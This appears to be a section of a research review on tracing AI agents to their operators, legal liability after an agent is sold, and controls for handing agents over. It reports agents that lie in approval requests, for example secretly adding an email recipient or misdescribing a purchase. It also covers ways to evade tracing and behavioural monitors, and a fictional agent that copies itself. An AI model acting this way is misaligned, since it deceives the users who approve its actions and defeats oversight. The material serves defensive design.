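Rewriting also makes the agent worse at its job. In the test with nine signals, the rewritten messages lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. In a hacking test with six signals, the agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. A scammer whose agent omits names and amounts would probably make less money. But these drawbacks apply only to an operator who uses an account that leads back to them.

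### From an account to an operator

Chocron and colleagues define the goal as finding the operator responsible for the agent, but the search finds an account. Their model closes the gap by assuming that the operator holds the account, which is often untrue:

| Who runs the agent | What the trace finds | How an investigator might get further |
|---|---|---|
| A business with its own model account | The business | No further step is needed if its details are correct |
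| A customer of a software firm that uses one account for everyone | The software firm | The firm searches its own logs for the same signal |
| A buyer who kept using the seller's account | The seller | Sale documents and recent payments |
| A customer of an unofficial reseller | An account the reseller controls | Payments, network addresses or the reseller's records |
| An intruder using a company's cloud account | The company | An investigation of the break-in |
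| Someone running a model on their own hardware | Nothing | Evidence from outside the model |

A trace can sometimes reveal a change of operator that a signature check would miss. Suppose the catering firm that bought the bakery's ordering agent kept the agent's private key but paid for the model through its own account. The flour mill's signature check would still point to the bakery, but a trace would lead to the caterer. But if the sale included the model account, both would point to the bakery, even if the vendor's contract prohibited the transfer.

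#### Resold access

Unofficial resale of model access is a large business. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. The laboratories bought access through proxy services, which forward customers' requests through their own accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic closed, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

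*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a four-layer supply chain, from merchants who obtain accounts to developers who use them. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. The resellers advertise openly and use accounts registered outside China, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026). *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that buyers of unofficial access have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion.

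A trace through one of these networks might lead to an account under an invented name, shared by many unrelated users. Suspending the account would cut off all of them, and the harmful agent could soon be running through another. The matching session would still be useful if the reseller kept logs and an authority could obtain them, but a reseller that relies on fraudulent accounts has little reason to help.

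Vendors can sometimes identify the people behind such accounts without the reseller's help. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched data about other requests to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also used network addresses and information from other companies. These are Anthropic's accusations against competitors. They concern campaigns of at least 150,000 exchanges, and a single scam conversation would give a vendor much less evidence.

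The person running an agent may not know which model it uses. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleges Chinese laboratories secretly sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own. If one of those customers ran a harmful agent, a trace would lead to the laboratory's fake account at Anthropic, and investigators would need the laboratory to identify the customer.

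#### Accounts inside a victim's systems

A trace can also lead to the victim of an earlier crime. SecurityBrief describes a case reported by Google in which an intruder used an exposed token to enter a company's cloud environment and then turned on AI services there. The company held the account, but it had not run the agents or agreed to their use. As with the stolen Drift tokens, an investigator relying on the logs would identify the wrong party. An authority should therefore ask the account holder about a possible break-in before treating a match as evidence of guilt.

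### What vendors check about their customers

Better identity checks at sign-up would make some traces more useful. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often to set up accounts. A phone number alone is weak evidence of identity. A 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers' attempts to automate sign-up for premium accounts, including the text-message check. It also describes tools that pool several accounts behind one connection, which could hide each user's pattern of activity from the vendor.

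Even a careful identity check shows only who opened the account, not who may be renting it now. A vendor could repeat the check when the payment method, country or pattern of use suddenly changes. This would catch some rentals but also inconvenience honest customers who travel or launch a new product. A reseller who keeps the original payment card and routes requests through the expected country might not trigger a new check.

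Verification can also help honest customers get access. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July attack with hosted models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security teams that want to use its models for defence. A vendor that knows its customers' identities can make such exceptions more safely, provided the approved customer is still the one using the account.

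### Models that operators host themselves

The method does not work on agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse the attack after the hosted models refused, and an attacker with similar hardware could also run a model this way. The method does cover open-weight models that an outside company hosts, if that company keeps logs and takes part.

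Many attackers still choose hosted models because they are convenient and capable. Chocron and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. These cases do not show what share of attackers use hosted models, because Anthropic is much less likely to learn about attackers who run their own.

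A trace may fail because the operator hosts the model itself, the vendor does not take part, or the agent never read the signal. An authority should not treat a failed trace as evidence that a suspect is innocent or that a human did the work.

### Privacy and misuse

A trace requires the vendor to search the sessions of many people who have nothing to do with the harm. Chocron and colleagues reply that the search takes place inside the vendor and does not reveal unrelated conversations to the authority. Tracing also doesn't require operators to register their agents in advance or identify themselves to every website. It is less intrusive than a universal identity requirement, but a false match could still give the authority an innocent customer's details. If the trace uses meaning-based signals, the vendor would also run classifiers over private conversations, perhaps to detect something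 as personal as the user's mood.

An authority could also abuse the system to identify a critic. For example, an official could email a unique code to an anonymous blogger who uses an agent to sort messages, then claim to be investigating harassment and ask vendors which account read the code. Chocron and colleagues would limit requests to authorised parties with a legitimate reason, record every request for audit, and require a review before anyone acts on a match. These safeguards would help, but their design assumes an honest vendor and leaves open who decides which reasons are legitimate.

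Publishing the method might also teach criminals how to avoid it. Chocron and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a defence without knowing its weaknesses, and that the techniques they tested are general ways of changing text, not new attacks on real systems. The argument is reasonable, especially since an operator can already avoid the method by hosting its own model.

The vendor also keeps each request secret from the operator. This stops a scammer from disappearing during an investigation, but a customer whom the trace wrongly identifies cannot object before the vendor suspends the account. If a match is based on meaning alone, the vendor could first limit the account's riskiest actions, then tell the customer and hear their explanation before closing the account.

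## Who answers in law after a transfer

After investigators link a harmful action to an agent, a court still has to decide who pays for the harm. Under existing European law, that depends mainly on who made the system, put their name on it or changed it. *How to Count AIs* proposes instead to give agents a legal form of their own, with a registered human owner. An unannounced change of operator is a problem for both approaches.

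### Becoming the provider under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. The high-risk category covers uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.

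An agent that handles emergency calls would be high-risk, unlike the bakery's flour agent. Suppose a software firm develops an agent that ranks emergency calls and sends out ambulances, and runs it under its own brand for a regional health service. The firm then sells the agent, including its private key, to an ambulance company.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the amended law, another party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

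- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Changing the operator or transferring a key does not by itself make the new operator the provider under Article 25. If the ambulance company keeps the old brand and software, the software firm is still the provider, even though it may have just sold the servers and logs it needs to monitor the agent. If the ambulance company puts its own name on the agent, it becomes the provider, though Article 25 allows a contract to divide the duties differently. Article 25 has no such wording for a company that becomes the provider by substantially modifying the agent or changing its purpose.

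A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original safety assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Retraining the dispatch agent on another region's calls could easily qualify. A retraining routine that the software firm had described and assessed in advance would probably not.

The general-purpose model inside the agent has a separate test. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the AI Act itself does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, and the working threshold depends on computing power:

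```
new model provider if:  computing used to modify the model
                        > 1/3 × computing used to train the original
```

Retraining on a few thousand emergency calls would use a tiny fraction of that amount. The ambulance company could therefore become the provider of the dispatch system without becoming the provider of the model.

#### What the first provider still owes

Once a new party becomes the provider, the first one is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it still has to cooperate. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The buyer of the dispatch agent could therefore ask the first provider whether the agent tends to misjudge calls from people with strong accents.

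A developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exemption doesn't seem to help the software firm, because its agent was high-risk from the start. The duty also leaves trade secrets protected, so the two sides may disagree about how much the buyer can see.

The company that supplies the agent's AI model must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. A buyer who becomes the provider should make its own agreement with the model company, because the seller's agreement may end with the sale.

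#### The new timetable

Companies do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also amended Article 25, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like the dispatch agent and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

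If a system reaches the market before the new dates, the high-risk rules generally apply to it only once somebody significantly changes its design. An ambulance company that bought the agent in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, but it would come under them if it redesigned the agent in 2028.

### Product liability for software

The AI Act regulates how companies build and supervise a system. A victim who wants compensation has to rely on other law, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). Under that directive, the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

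The directive, as corrected in May, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) still refers to products placed on the market after 9 December, which leaves out those first placed on the market that day. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, unless a later substantial modification brings them under the new rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software as a product in its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles. This includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

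#### Updates and control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence does not apply to software the manufacturer still controls, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The software firm would be liable if it could have fixed a dangerous security flaw in the dispatch agent but did not. If it supplied the fix and the agent's owner failed to install it, the firm would not be liable for the missing update.

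A manufacturer also has control over changes it authorises somebody else to make. If the sale contract expressly allows the ambulance company to retrain the agent, a court might find that the software firm authorised the retraining and is liable for a defect that results from it.

If a party substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service, that party becomes a manufacturer too. The directive uses the definition in product safety law where there is one. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

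- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

An AI system can meet these conditions through continuous learning, without anyone issuing an update. Under the recitals, such a modification dates from when it happens, and a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

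#### Time limits and kinds of damage

A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the identity of a party that can be liable. A secret sale can delay the start of this period, because the victim may not know who retrained the agent. But the right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, whatever the victim knew. For an agent first supplied in January 2027, that is January 2037. A substantial modification in June 2030 would start a new ten-year period for the modified version, but a sale alone would not.

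The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property used only for business or data used for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination. If the caterer who bought the bakery's agent never paid for nine tonnes of flour, the mill would have to use contract law. A person whose records leaked through a stolen token would need data protection law. The directive therefore leaves out much of the harm that a hidden change of operator is likely to cause.

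It could still affect marketplaces that sell agents to consumers. If a marketplace makes it look as though it supplies an agent itself, and nobody can identify a liable party in the EU, the marketplace is liable unless it names such a party or its own supplier within one month of a victim's request. This gives marketplaces a good reason to record who their sellers are.

### The dispatch agent in three versions

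In each version below, the agent sends an ambulance to the wrong address and a caller's injury gets worse. The agent reached the market after both laws started to apply.

| | Sold unchanged | Sold and retrained | Run under a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider under the AI Act | Software firm, unless the buyer puts its name on the agent | Ambulance company, if the modification is substantial | Software firm, if the thief changes nothing |
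| Liable for a defect | Software firm | Ambulance company, or the software firm if it authorised the retraining | Software firm, but only if its own product was defective |
| Evidence the caller needs | Whether the defect existed before the sale | What the retraining changed and who allowed it | How the thief got the key and what software was running |

If the agent is sold unchanged, the ambulance company is not liable under the directive just because it runs the agent. If it ignored repeated warnings about wrong addresses, the caller could sue it for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. If the software firm also hands over its ability to supply updates, the directive may leave a gap. The firm may escape liability for defects that arise later, and the ambulance company is not a manufacturer because it has not changed the agent.

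**Sold and retrained.** The ambulance company can defend itself by proving that the defect is in a part its modification did not affect. This is easy enough if the fault is in a separate map program, but much harder if it is in the model, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways. If both companies are liable, the caller can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. Their contract can settle how they share the cost but cannot limit what they owe the caller.

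If someone runs the agent under a stolen key, the software firm's liability depends on how the theft happened. If a security flaw made the agent less safe than the public could expect, the thief's involvement does not reduce the firm's liability. If an employee posted the key on a public website, the product might not be defective, and the caller would then have to show negligence. The thief is liable under ordinary national law, but the caller would have to find them to recover anything from them.

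Read literally, Article 25 of the AI Act would make a thief who substantially modified the agent its new provider, and would require the software firm to cooperate with the thief by handing over documentation. It is hard to imagine a court enforcing this, but the example shows that the article was written for cases where the new party took over the system lawfully.

The dispatch order carries the same valid signature in all three versions. The signature helps identify the agent, but the outcome depends on brand names, software versions and who could supply updates. A hash of the software taken before the sale would help prove whether the buyer changed it. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and presumes a defect if the company refuses.

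### Why agents are hard to count

Both European laws assume that somebody can identify the system that caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* gives a fictional example in which this is difficult. In 2030, a Claude agent offers to speed up a family's internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, which work with models from other companies and an outside service called MeshBoost. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude build that approved the connection.

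The copies and the original could count as one agent or as 18. Counting by model would separate Claude from the other companies' models, even though they were working together. Counting by running instance would produce a long list of agents that existed for only a few seconds. An agent's model, instructions and memory can also be replaced one at a time, with no obvious point at which it becomes a different agent. If somebody copies an agent, the two copies have an equal claim to be the original.

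Ideally, the paper would group AIs by shared goals, so that a penalty affects the ones that caused the harm. But nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes to avoid this problem with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A national registry would list its owners and public keys. The law would treat anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials as an act of the A-corp, however many AIs took part.

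One or more AIs would hold a master key with full power over the A-corp. They could issue limited tokens to others, such as permission to inspect network settings or to spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each token against the registry before accepting it. After an incident, investigators could follow the records back to a person:

```
action → token → chain of delegation → master key → A-corp → registered owner
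```

Signatures can prove each link as far as the master key, but the owner's name is only a register entry.

The paper predicts that the AIs in an A-corp will organise themselves, because they need its money and computing power to achieve their goals. An AI that gave the master key to another with different goals could lose everything. A-corps that made this mistake would run out of money, and the survivors would behave more like single agents with consistent goals. The argument is plausible for AIs that plan carefully, but it concerns an economy that does not exist yet.

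The paper predicts that too few people will adopt A-corps voluntarily. It proposes eventually requiring agents to use them for significant public actions and requiring businesses to check their credentials. A business that did not check might share liability for any resulting harm.

### When the shares or the master key change hands

The sale of an A-corp's shares could be as hard to notice as the sale of any other company, because the A-corp keeps the same number, contracts and possibly keys. The paper proposes that a change of ownership take effect only once it is publicly registered, as with land. A buyer who failed to register would have paid for shares that still belonged to the seller, so most honest buyers would register promptly.

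A dishonest buyer may be able to control the A-corp without buying its shares, because whoever holds the master key can spend its money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The registered owner could secretly sell that key and remain on the register, or a thief could copy it. In both cases, investigators would trace valid signatures to the registered owner.

The paper's main protection is the strong incentive A-corps have to guard their keys. The paper also treats every properly signed act as binding, even if the AI that signed it misused its authority. Victims can therefore claim against the A-corp's assets without proving who held the key. An owner whose key is stolen could lose their stake in the A-corp, but by default no more than that.

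Under that limit, if an A-corp with €20,000 causes €300,000 of damage, a victim may recover only €20,000. A court could make the owner pay more if the owner had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the harmful act. The paper leaves open the option of unlimited liability if these exceptions prove too weak.

An A-corp's number may also stop representing stable goals when the owner changes. A new owner might install AI managers with different goals the next day. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the owner could also take out the money and close the A-corp.

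#### What an ownership register could add

A useful register would record an entity's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, as well as the names on its shares. Otherwise a buyer could pay a friend to appear as the owner. Existing US registers often lack information on beneficial owners. According to the paper, many states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners, and a federal reporting rule now exempts companies created in the US.

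Anyone who deals with an A-corp also needs to know when control of it changes. The paper compares its system to a credit card payment, in which the shop checks the card but does not normally learn who the cardholder is, so the flour mill could accept orders from an A-corp for years without noticing that the A-corp had a new owner. The registry could include the date of the last change of control in every credential check, without naming the owner.

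A state registry could also cancel the master key at each registered sale and require a new one, much as ERC-8004 clears an agent's wallet when its token is transferred. The seller could then no longer use the old key to act for the A-corp. Unlike a blockchain registry, a state registry would have an administrator who could replace a stolen key after checking the owner's identity. These measures would not expose an owner who secretly lends the new key to somebody else.

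### Personhood for agents without an owner

An A-corp must have a human owner, so it does not help with an agent that keeps running after its owner has died or disappeared. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest giving such an agent a limited form of legal personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful. Under this approach, an agent could make contracts and face penalties without being conscious or having the right to vote.

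Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and allow a claim against the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. This became useful because ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind several companies. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order someone to stop running its software.

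For this to work, the agent has to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Leibo and colleagues suggest an official registration or a cryptographic address. The address would still be useful after a change of operator, because the victim could bring a claim without first finding the new operator.

The comparison with ships is weaker for seizure. A ship is in one place and has to enter a port eventually, whereas an agent can have copies in several countries. A court could not easily take money from a wallet whose keys are in sealed hardware, like those of Spore.fun's agents. An order against a cloud company or an exchange that the agent depends on might work better, but it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

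#### Does personhood obscure human responsibility?

*How to Count AIs* cites several critics who worry that legal status for AI would distract from the people behind it. Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would keep responsibility with people and the firms that deploy agents. Lynn LoPucki would ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime.

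The paper replies that human liability is necessary but insufficient. It compares an agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. The law may hold the employer liable, but it also needs to punish the employee. Similarly, an owner who takes reasonable care may still be unable to predict everything an agent does. The comparison has a weakness, because a murderer loses their own freedom, while an A-corp loses money that may have come from its owner. It is still uncertain whether the threat of losing that money would deter the AIs in charge.

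The critics' concern is strongest when giving an agent legal status takes away a claim against a person. If the ambulance company moved its dispatch agent into an A-corp with €20,000, an injured caller could still sue the software firm over a defect. But the caller might be able to sue only the A-corp for careless operation, and not the ambulance company, which has much larger assets. The law could prevent this by keeping the company liable for its own carelessness and making the A-corp an additional source of compensation.

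The choice is different when an agent has no known owner, because there may be no human defendant for it to replace. Seizing its money would at least give victims something. The court should keep looking for whoever built it, funded it or profited from it, since otherwise an owner could hide and leave the agent liable in their place.

A claim against the agent itself would also affect later sales. In maritime law, certain claims stay with a ship when it is sold, so a buyer may have to pay for damage the ship caused before the purchase. If the same rule applied to agents, a seller could not escape a claim by transferring the agent, and the buyer would have a strong reason to ask about past incidents. Buyers would need a public list of pending claims to check before agreeing on a price.

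## Controls for a handover: operations and contracts

After checking for pending claims and agreeing on a price, a buyer must take over the agent so that the seller can no longer use it. In a hypothetical case, firm A runs an agent that buys office supplies for 30 small companies, and sells it to firm B. The sale includes the agent's signing key, the customers' delegations and two years of stored memory. The agent can place up to 20 orders a day in total across its customers, each for up to $500. A payment provider enforces these limits, so changing the agent's software cannot bypass them.

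### From pause to restart

#### Pausing with orders still open

Firm A pauses the agent at 08:00 on a Monday. A second copy or a delayed job might still send orders, so the payment provider also blocks new orders. Eleven orders are on their way to customers, and one has an unknown outcome because the connection failed before the supplier replied. If firm B's agent assumes this order failed and sends it again, the customer may get two deliveries.

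*HGC* (Majid, 2026) addresses handovers in which an organisation switches from one agent provider to another. The organisation controls a "host", which keeps the permissions and records, while the provider's software can only propose actions. The host may send each approved action once, and it uses up its right to send the action just before sending it. A crash can therefore leave an order unsent, but the host will not send it twice. If the result of an action is unknown, the host blocks anything that might conflict with that action until there is evidence of what happened, even if a new provider takes over in the meantime. Order numbers alone would not prevent duplicates, because a new agent might give the same purchase a different number.

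HGC assumes that the organisation and its host stay the same. Either may change in a sale, so firm A has to give firm B a list of open orders, and one of the firms has to ask the supplier about the missing reply before the restart. Majid presents a design with 13 proposed tests, but no implementation or measurements.

#### Finding and replacing the credentials

Surapani and colleagues list what a company should register for each agent, including its owner, operator, tools, memory stores and right to create other agents. Firm A can use such a register as a checklist. It should also search its payment records and login history for access that nobody registered.

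| Firm A's access | What firm B gets | What happens to the old access |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A new key that firm B generates | The old key signs the transfer, then the registry revokes it |
| Payment token, valid for 90 more days | A new token with a lower limit | The payment provider cancels it |
| Delegations from 30 customers | New grants that name firm B | They end at the handover |
| Logins at 12 suppliers | New accounts | Firm A closes them once the open orders arrive |
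| Account with the model vendor | Its own account | Firm A exports its records and cancels the agent's API key |
| Stored memory | A copy under a new storage key | Firm A deletes its copy, apart from records it must keep |
| Cloud logins and backups | Nothing | Firm A removes the agent's software and keys from them |

Firm B generates its private key on its own equipment, so firm A never has it. Firm A uses the old key one last time to sign a statement that names the new public key, and firm B signs the same statement with the new key. Under *OpenAgenet*, registering again or resubmitting the same identifier does not prove a transfer. If firm A has lost the old key, the registry has to follow a recovery process that others can audit. This exception needs care because a thief could also claim to have lost the key.

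#### Revoking the old credentials

The old signing key and payment token stop working at 09:00, and both firms record the time. Suppose they had forgotten the payment token. The most that somebody could spend with it is:

```
maximum loss = days left × orders per day × limit per order
             = 90 × 20 × $500
             = $900,000
```

If the token expired within the hour, its holder could still place all 20 orders first and spend the full daily limit of $10,000. If the daily count reset at midnight during that hour, the holder could spend $20,000. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this. The payment provider should also count orders under the old and new tokens together, or two operators could each spend the full limit on the same day.

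A supplier that accepts an order after 09:00 may still have a claim. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority. But at common law, a principal who has presented the agent as authorised can still be bound to a third party who acts in good faith and has not heard of the revocation. The firms should therefore send every supplier the revocation time and the new public key, and keep proof of delivery.

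#### Asking the customers again

Firm A writes to the 30 customers, because they know firm A and have no reason to trust a message from firm B. A thief could send a similar message, so the customers should confirm the change through firm A's usual website or phone number, not through a link in the message. Each new grant names firm B and its key, and has a spending limit and an end date. By Friday, two customers have refused and four have not replied, so the agent will restart only for the 24 who have agreed.

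If firm B uses a different model vendor, the customers' purchase records will go to another company, and the letter should mention this. Under HGC, accepting a new provider does not by itself permit the organisation to send it confidential data.

#### Checking the memory and testing the agent

Firm B deletes the agent's memory of the two customers who refused and locks the records of the four who have not replied. It then checks the agent's instructions and memory for rules that favour a particular supplier or skip an approval.

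Next, firm B replays 200 past requests with ordering switched off and compares the results with those of firm A's original agent. Firm B can also compare more than the final choice of supplier by using *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method published in March. It reduces each run to 14 numbers that describe, among other things, how often the agent used each tool.

An unchanged agent also varies from one run to the next. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that model services disagreed with their own earlier answers on a median of 2.8% of questions under one scoring method and 25% under another, which was applied to a different set of questions. Firm A should therefore run the original agent twice before the pause. If the two runs choose different suppliers for 3% of requests, and firm B's version differs from them on 12%, something has probably changed. If the two original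 runs differ on 11%, a 12% difference is little evidence of a change.

#### Restarting with lower limits

| Days after the restart | Orders per day | Limit per order | Most the agent can spend per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 5 | $100 | $500 |
| 8–14 | 10 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 15 onwards | 20 | $500 | $10,000 |

In the first two weeks, the agent can spend at most $21,000, compared with $140,000 under the full limit. Customers who need something more expensive have to order it themselves. Before each increase, somebody should compare the agent's orders with the deliveries, because a dishonest operator could behave well until the limit goes up.

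Firm B should also ask its customers before connecting the agent to a new tool, such as their email. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that existing delegation methods fix an agent's permissions when the user grants them, so an ability the agent gains later does not trigger a new request.

#### Keeping firm A's logs

A customer may complain in August about an order from February, when firm A still ran the agent, so firm A should export its records before closing any accounts. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers, for example, OpenAI deletes the business's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, with some exceptions.

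Stuff (2026) notes that each company uses its own identifiers and language for permissions, so a dispute can remain unresolved even when every company produces its logs. Firms A and B should make a list that matches the old order numbers, customer names and keys to the new ones. Each firm can also keep a hash of the complete archive so it can detect whether the other changes it later.

### Controls that work when nobody announces the sale

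Suppose instead that firm A quietly sells its keys and logins, and firm B carries on under firm A's name without a pause, a letter or a new key. The customers, suppliers and payment provider can then rely only on controls that apply to every order, whoever sent it.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders in public services and business, Loosemore (2026) recommends two sets of controls. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence. The service should also control the action itself by capping spending, asking the user again before anything unusual, issuing a receipt and providing a way to undo the result. This second set still applies when the agent's evidence is missing or out of date.

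The company that moves the money or goods has to enforce the limits. In the arrangement Fortune (2026) describes, the retailer compares each purchase with a signed record of what the user allowed. If the user did not allow buying, the retailer blocks the sale, even if the agent has wider access to the account.

A daily cap does not limit the total loss, which depends on how soon somebody notices:

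```
maximum loss = daily limit × days until somebody notices
```

If the customers check their orders once a month, firm B could misspend $300,000 in 30 days without exceeding the limit. If they read a weekly statement, the maximum is $70,000. The receipts should go to an address that the agent can't read or change, because an operator who controls the customer's inbox could delete them.

A supplier could reduce the loss further by holding an order to a new delivery address for 24 hours so that the customer can cancel it. This works for printer paper, but a thief can spend a gift card code within seconds, so goods like gift cards need confirmation before the sale. Loosemore does not yet know whether the approach will work outside payments, for benefits, health or housing.

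Customers who ignore their receipts may have to bear the loss from a transaction error. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its own agents, including the personal agents it calls Dots, responsible for the agents' transactions. The terms require users to set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their payment provider.

The law is less clear about who pays when an agent goes over its limit. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that UK regulators might take the same approach as in their rules for people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster. In most of those cases, the sender's payment company must reimburse the customer up to £85,000, and the recipient's payment company covers half. Regulators have not yet said whether they will do this for agents.

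### Approving the exact action

Asking for confirmation helps only if the question is accurate. An operator who controls the agent can make it write "Order printer paper for $80" while it orders a $480 phone to another address. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested a system that prevents this. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed action to a gateway, a separate program that it cannot control.
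2. The gateway turns the action into a standard description that covers every detail, and computes its hash.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway has written from this description. If the agent's own explanation appears at all, the card marks it as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, a key on the phone signs the hash, together with a number that works once.
5. The gateway carries out the action it stored, even if the agent later sends a different one.

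Many current tools do not provide this protection. The researchers examined ten software packages for building agents, and in four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure it, somebody could change an action after the user had approved it. Approvals also differ in scope between products. Majid notes that an approval in DeepSeek's agent software covers one tool call, while one in OpenAI's Codex can cover a category of commands for a whole session. If firm B moved the agent to new software, a customer's approval of one order could end up covering many orders.

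The new system's main advantage was that the approver saw what the agent was really about to do:

| | Agent's own description | Card written by the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks when the agent lied, with a simulated careful approver | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that 15 AI models refused to approve | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the same models refused | 0% | 16% |

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. All 15 models approved the agent's description, which omitted the second address, and refused the gateway's card, which included it.

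Most of the refusals of harmless requests happened because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those cases, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. The study had no human participants, so it does not show how often a busy office manager would notice a wrong delivery address. When a simulated approver trusted the agent's explanation on the card, 54% of attacks still succeeded.

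An operator can also send repeated approval requests until the customer gives in. Against a simulated approver, this worked 45% to 60% of the time, even with limits on repeated requests. The operator can also split a large purchase into pieces too small to need approval. The gateway can request approval again when activity passes a threshold, by default $200 or five actions in ten minutes. That default would be too low for an agent that places $500 orders, and the extra requests might teach customers to approve without reading.

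The system is designed for an agent that an attacker fully controls, and a hostile new operator is in the same position as that attacker. Even with all of firm A's keys, firm B could not approve an order, because the approval key is on the customer's phone. But this protection works only if someone other than firm A runs the gateway. If firm A ran it and sold it with the agent, firm B could change what the card shows or send orders without asking the customer. The payment provider is a better choice because it stays the same after the sale. It should also prevent the agent's operator from registering a phone on a customer's behalf.

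### Monitoring for changed behaviour

Customers and the payment provider can also look for signs that an agent has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that needs only ordinary access to a model service. It regularly sends the service the same questions and accumulates evidence of any change in the answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that one service's answers differed from its answers two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, compared with 2.0% from normal variation.

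A monitor like this would probably detect a switch to a much cheaper model, but not if firm B kept the model and sent the goods elsewhere. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that behavioural tests are useful for detecting unintended changes but much weaker as proof of identity against somebody who wants to cheat. If the monitor's questions are public, firm B could recognise them and pass them to the old model while a different one handles the orders. Whoever runs the monitor should therefore keep some of the questions secret.

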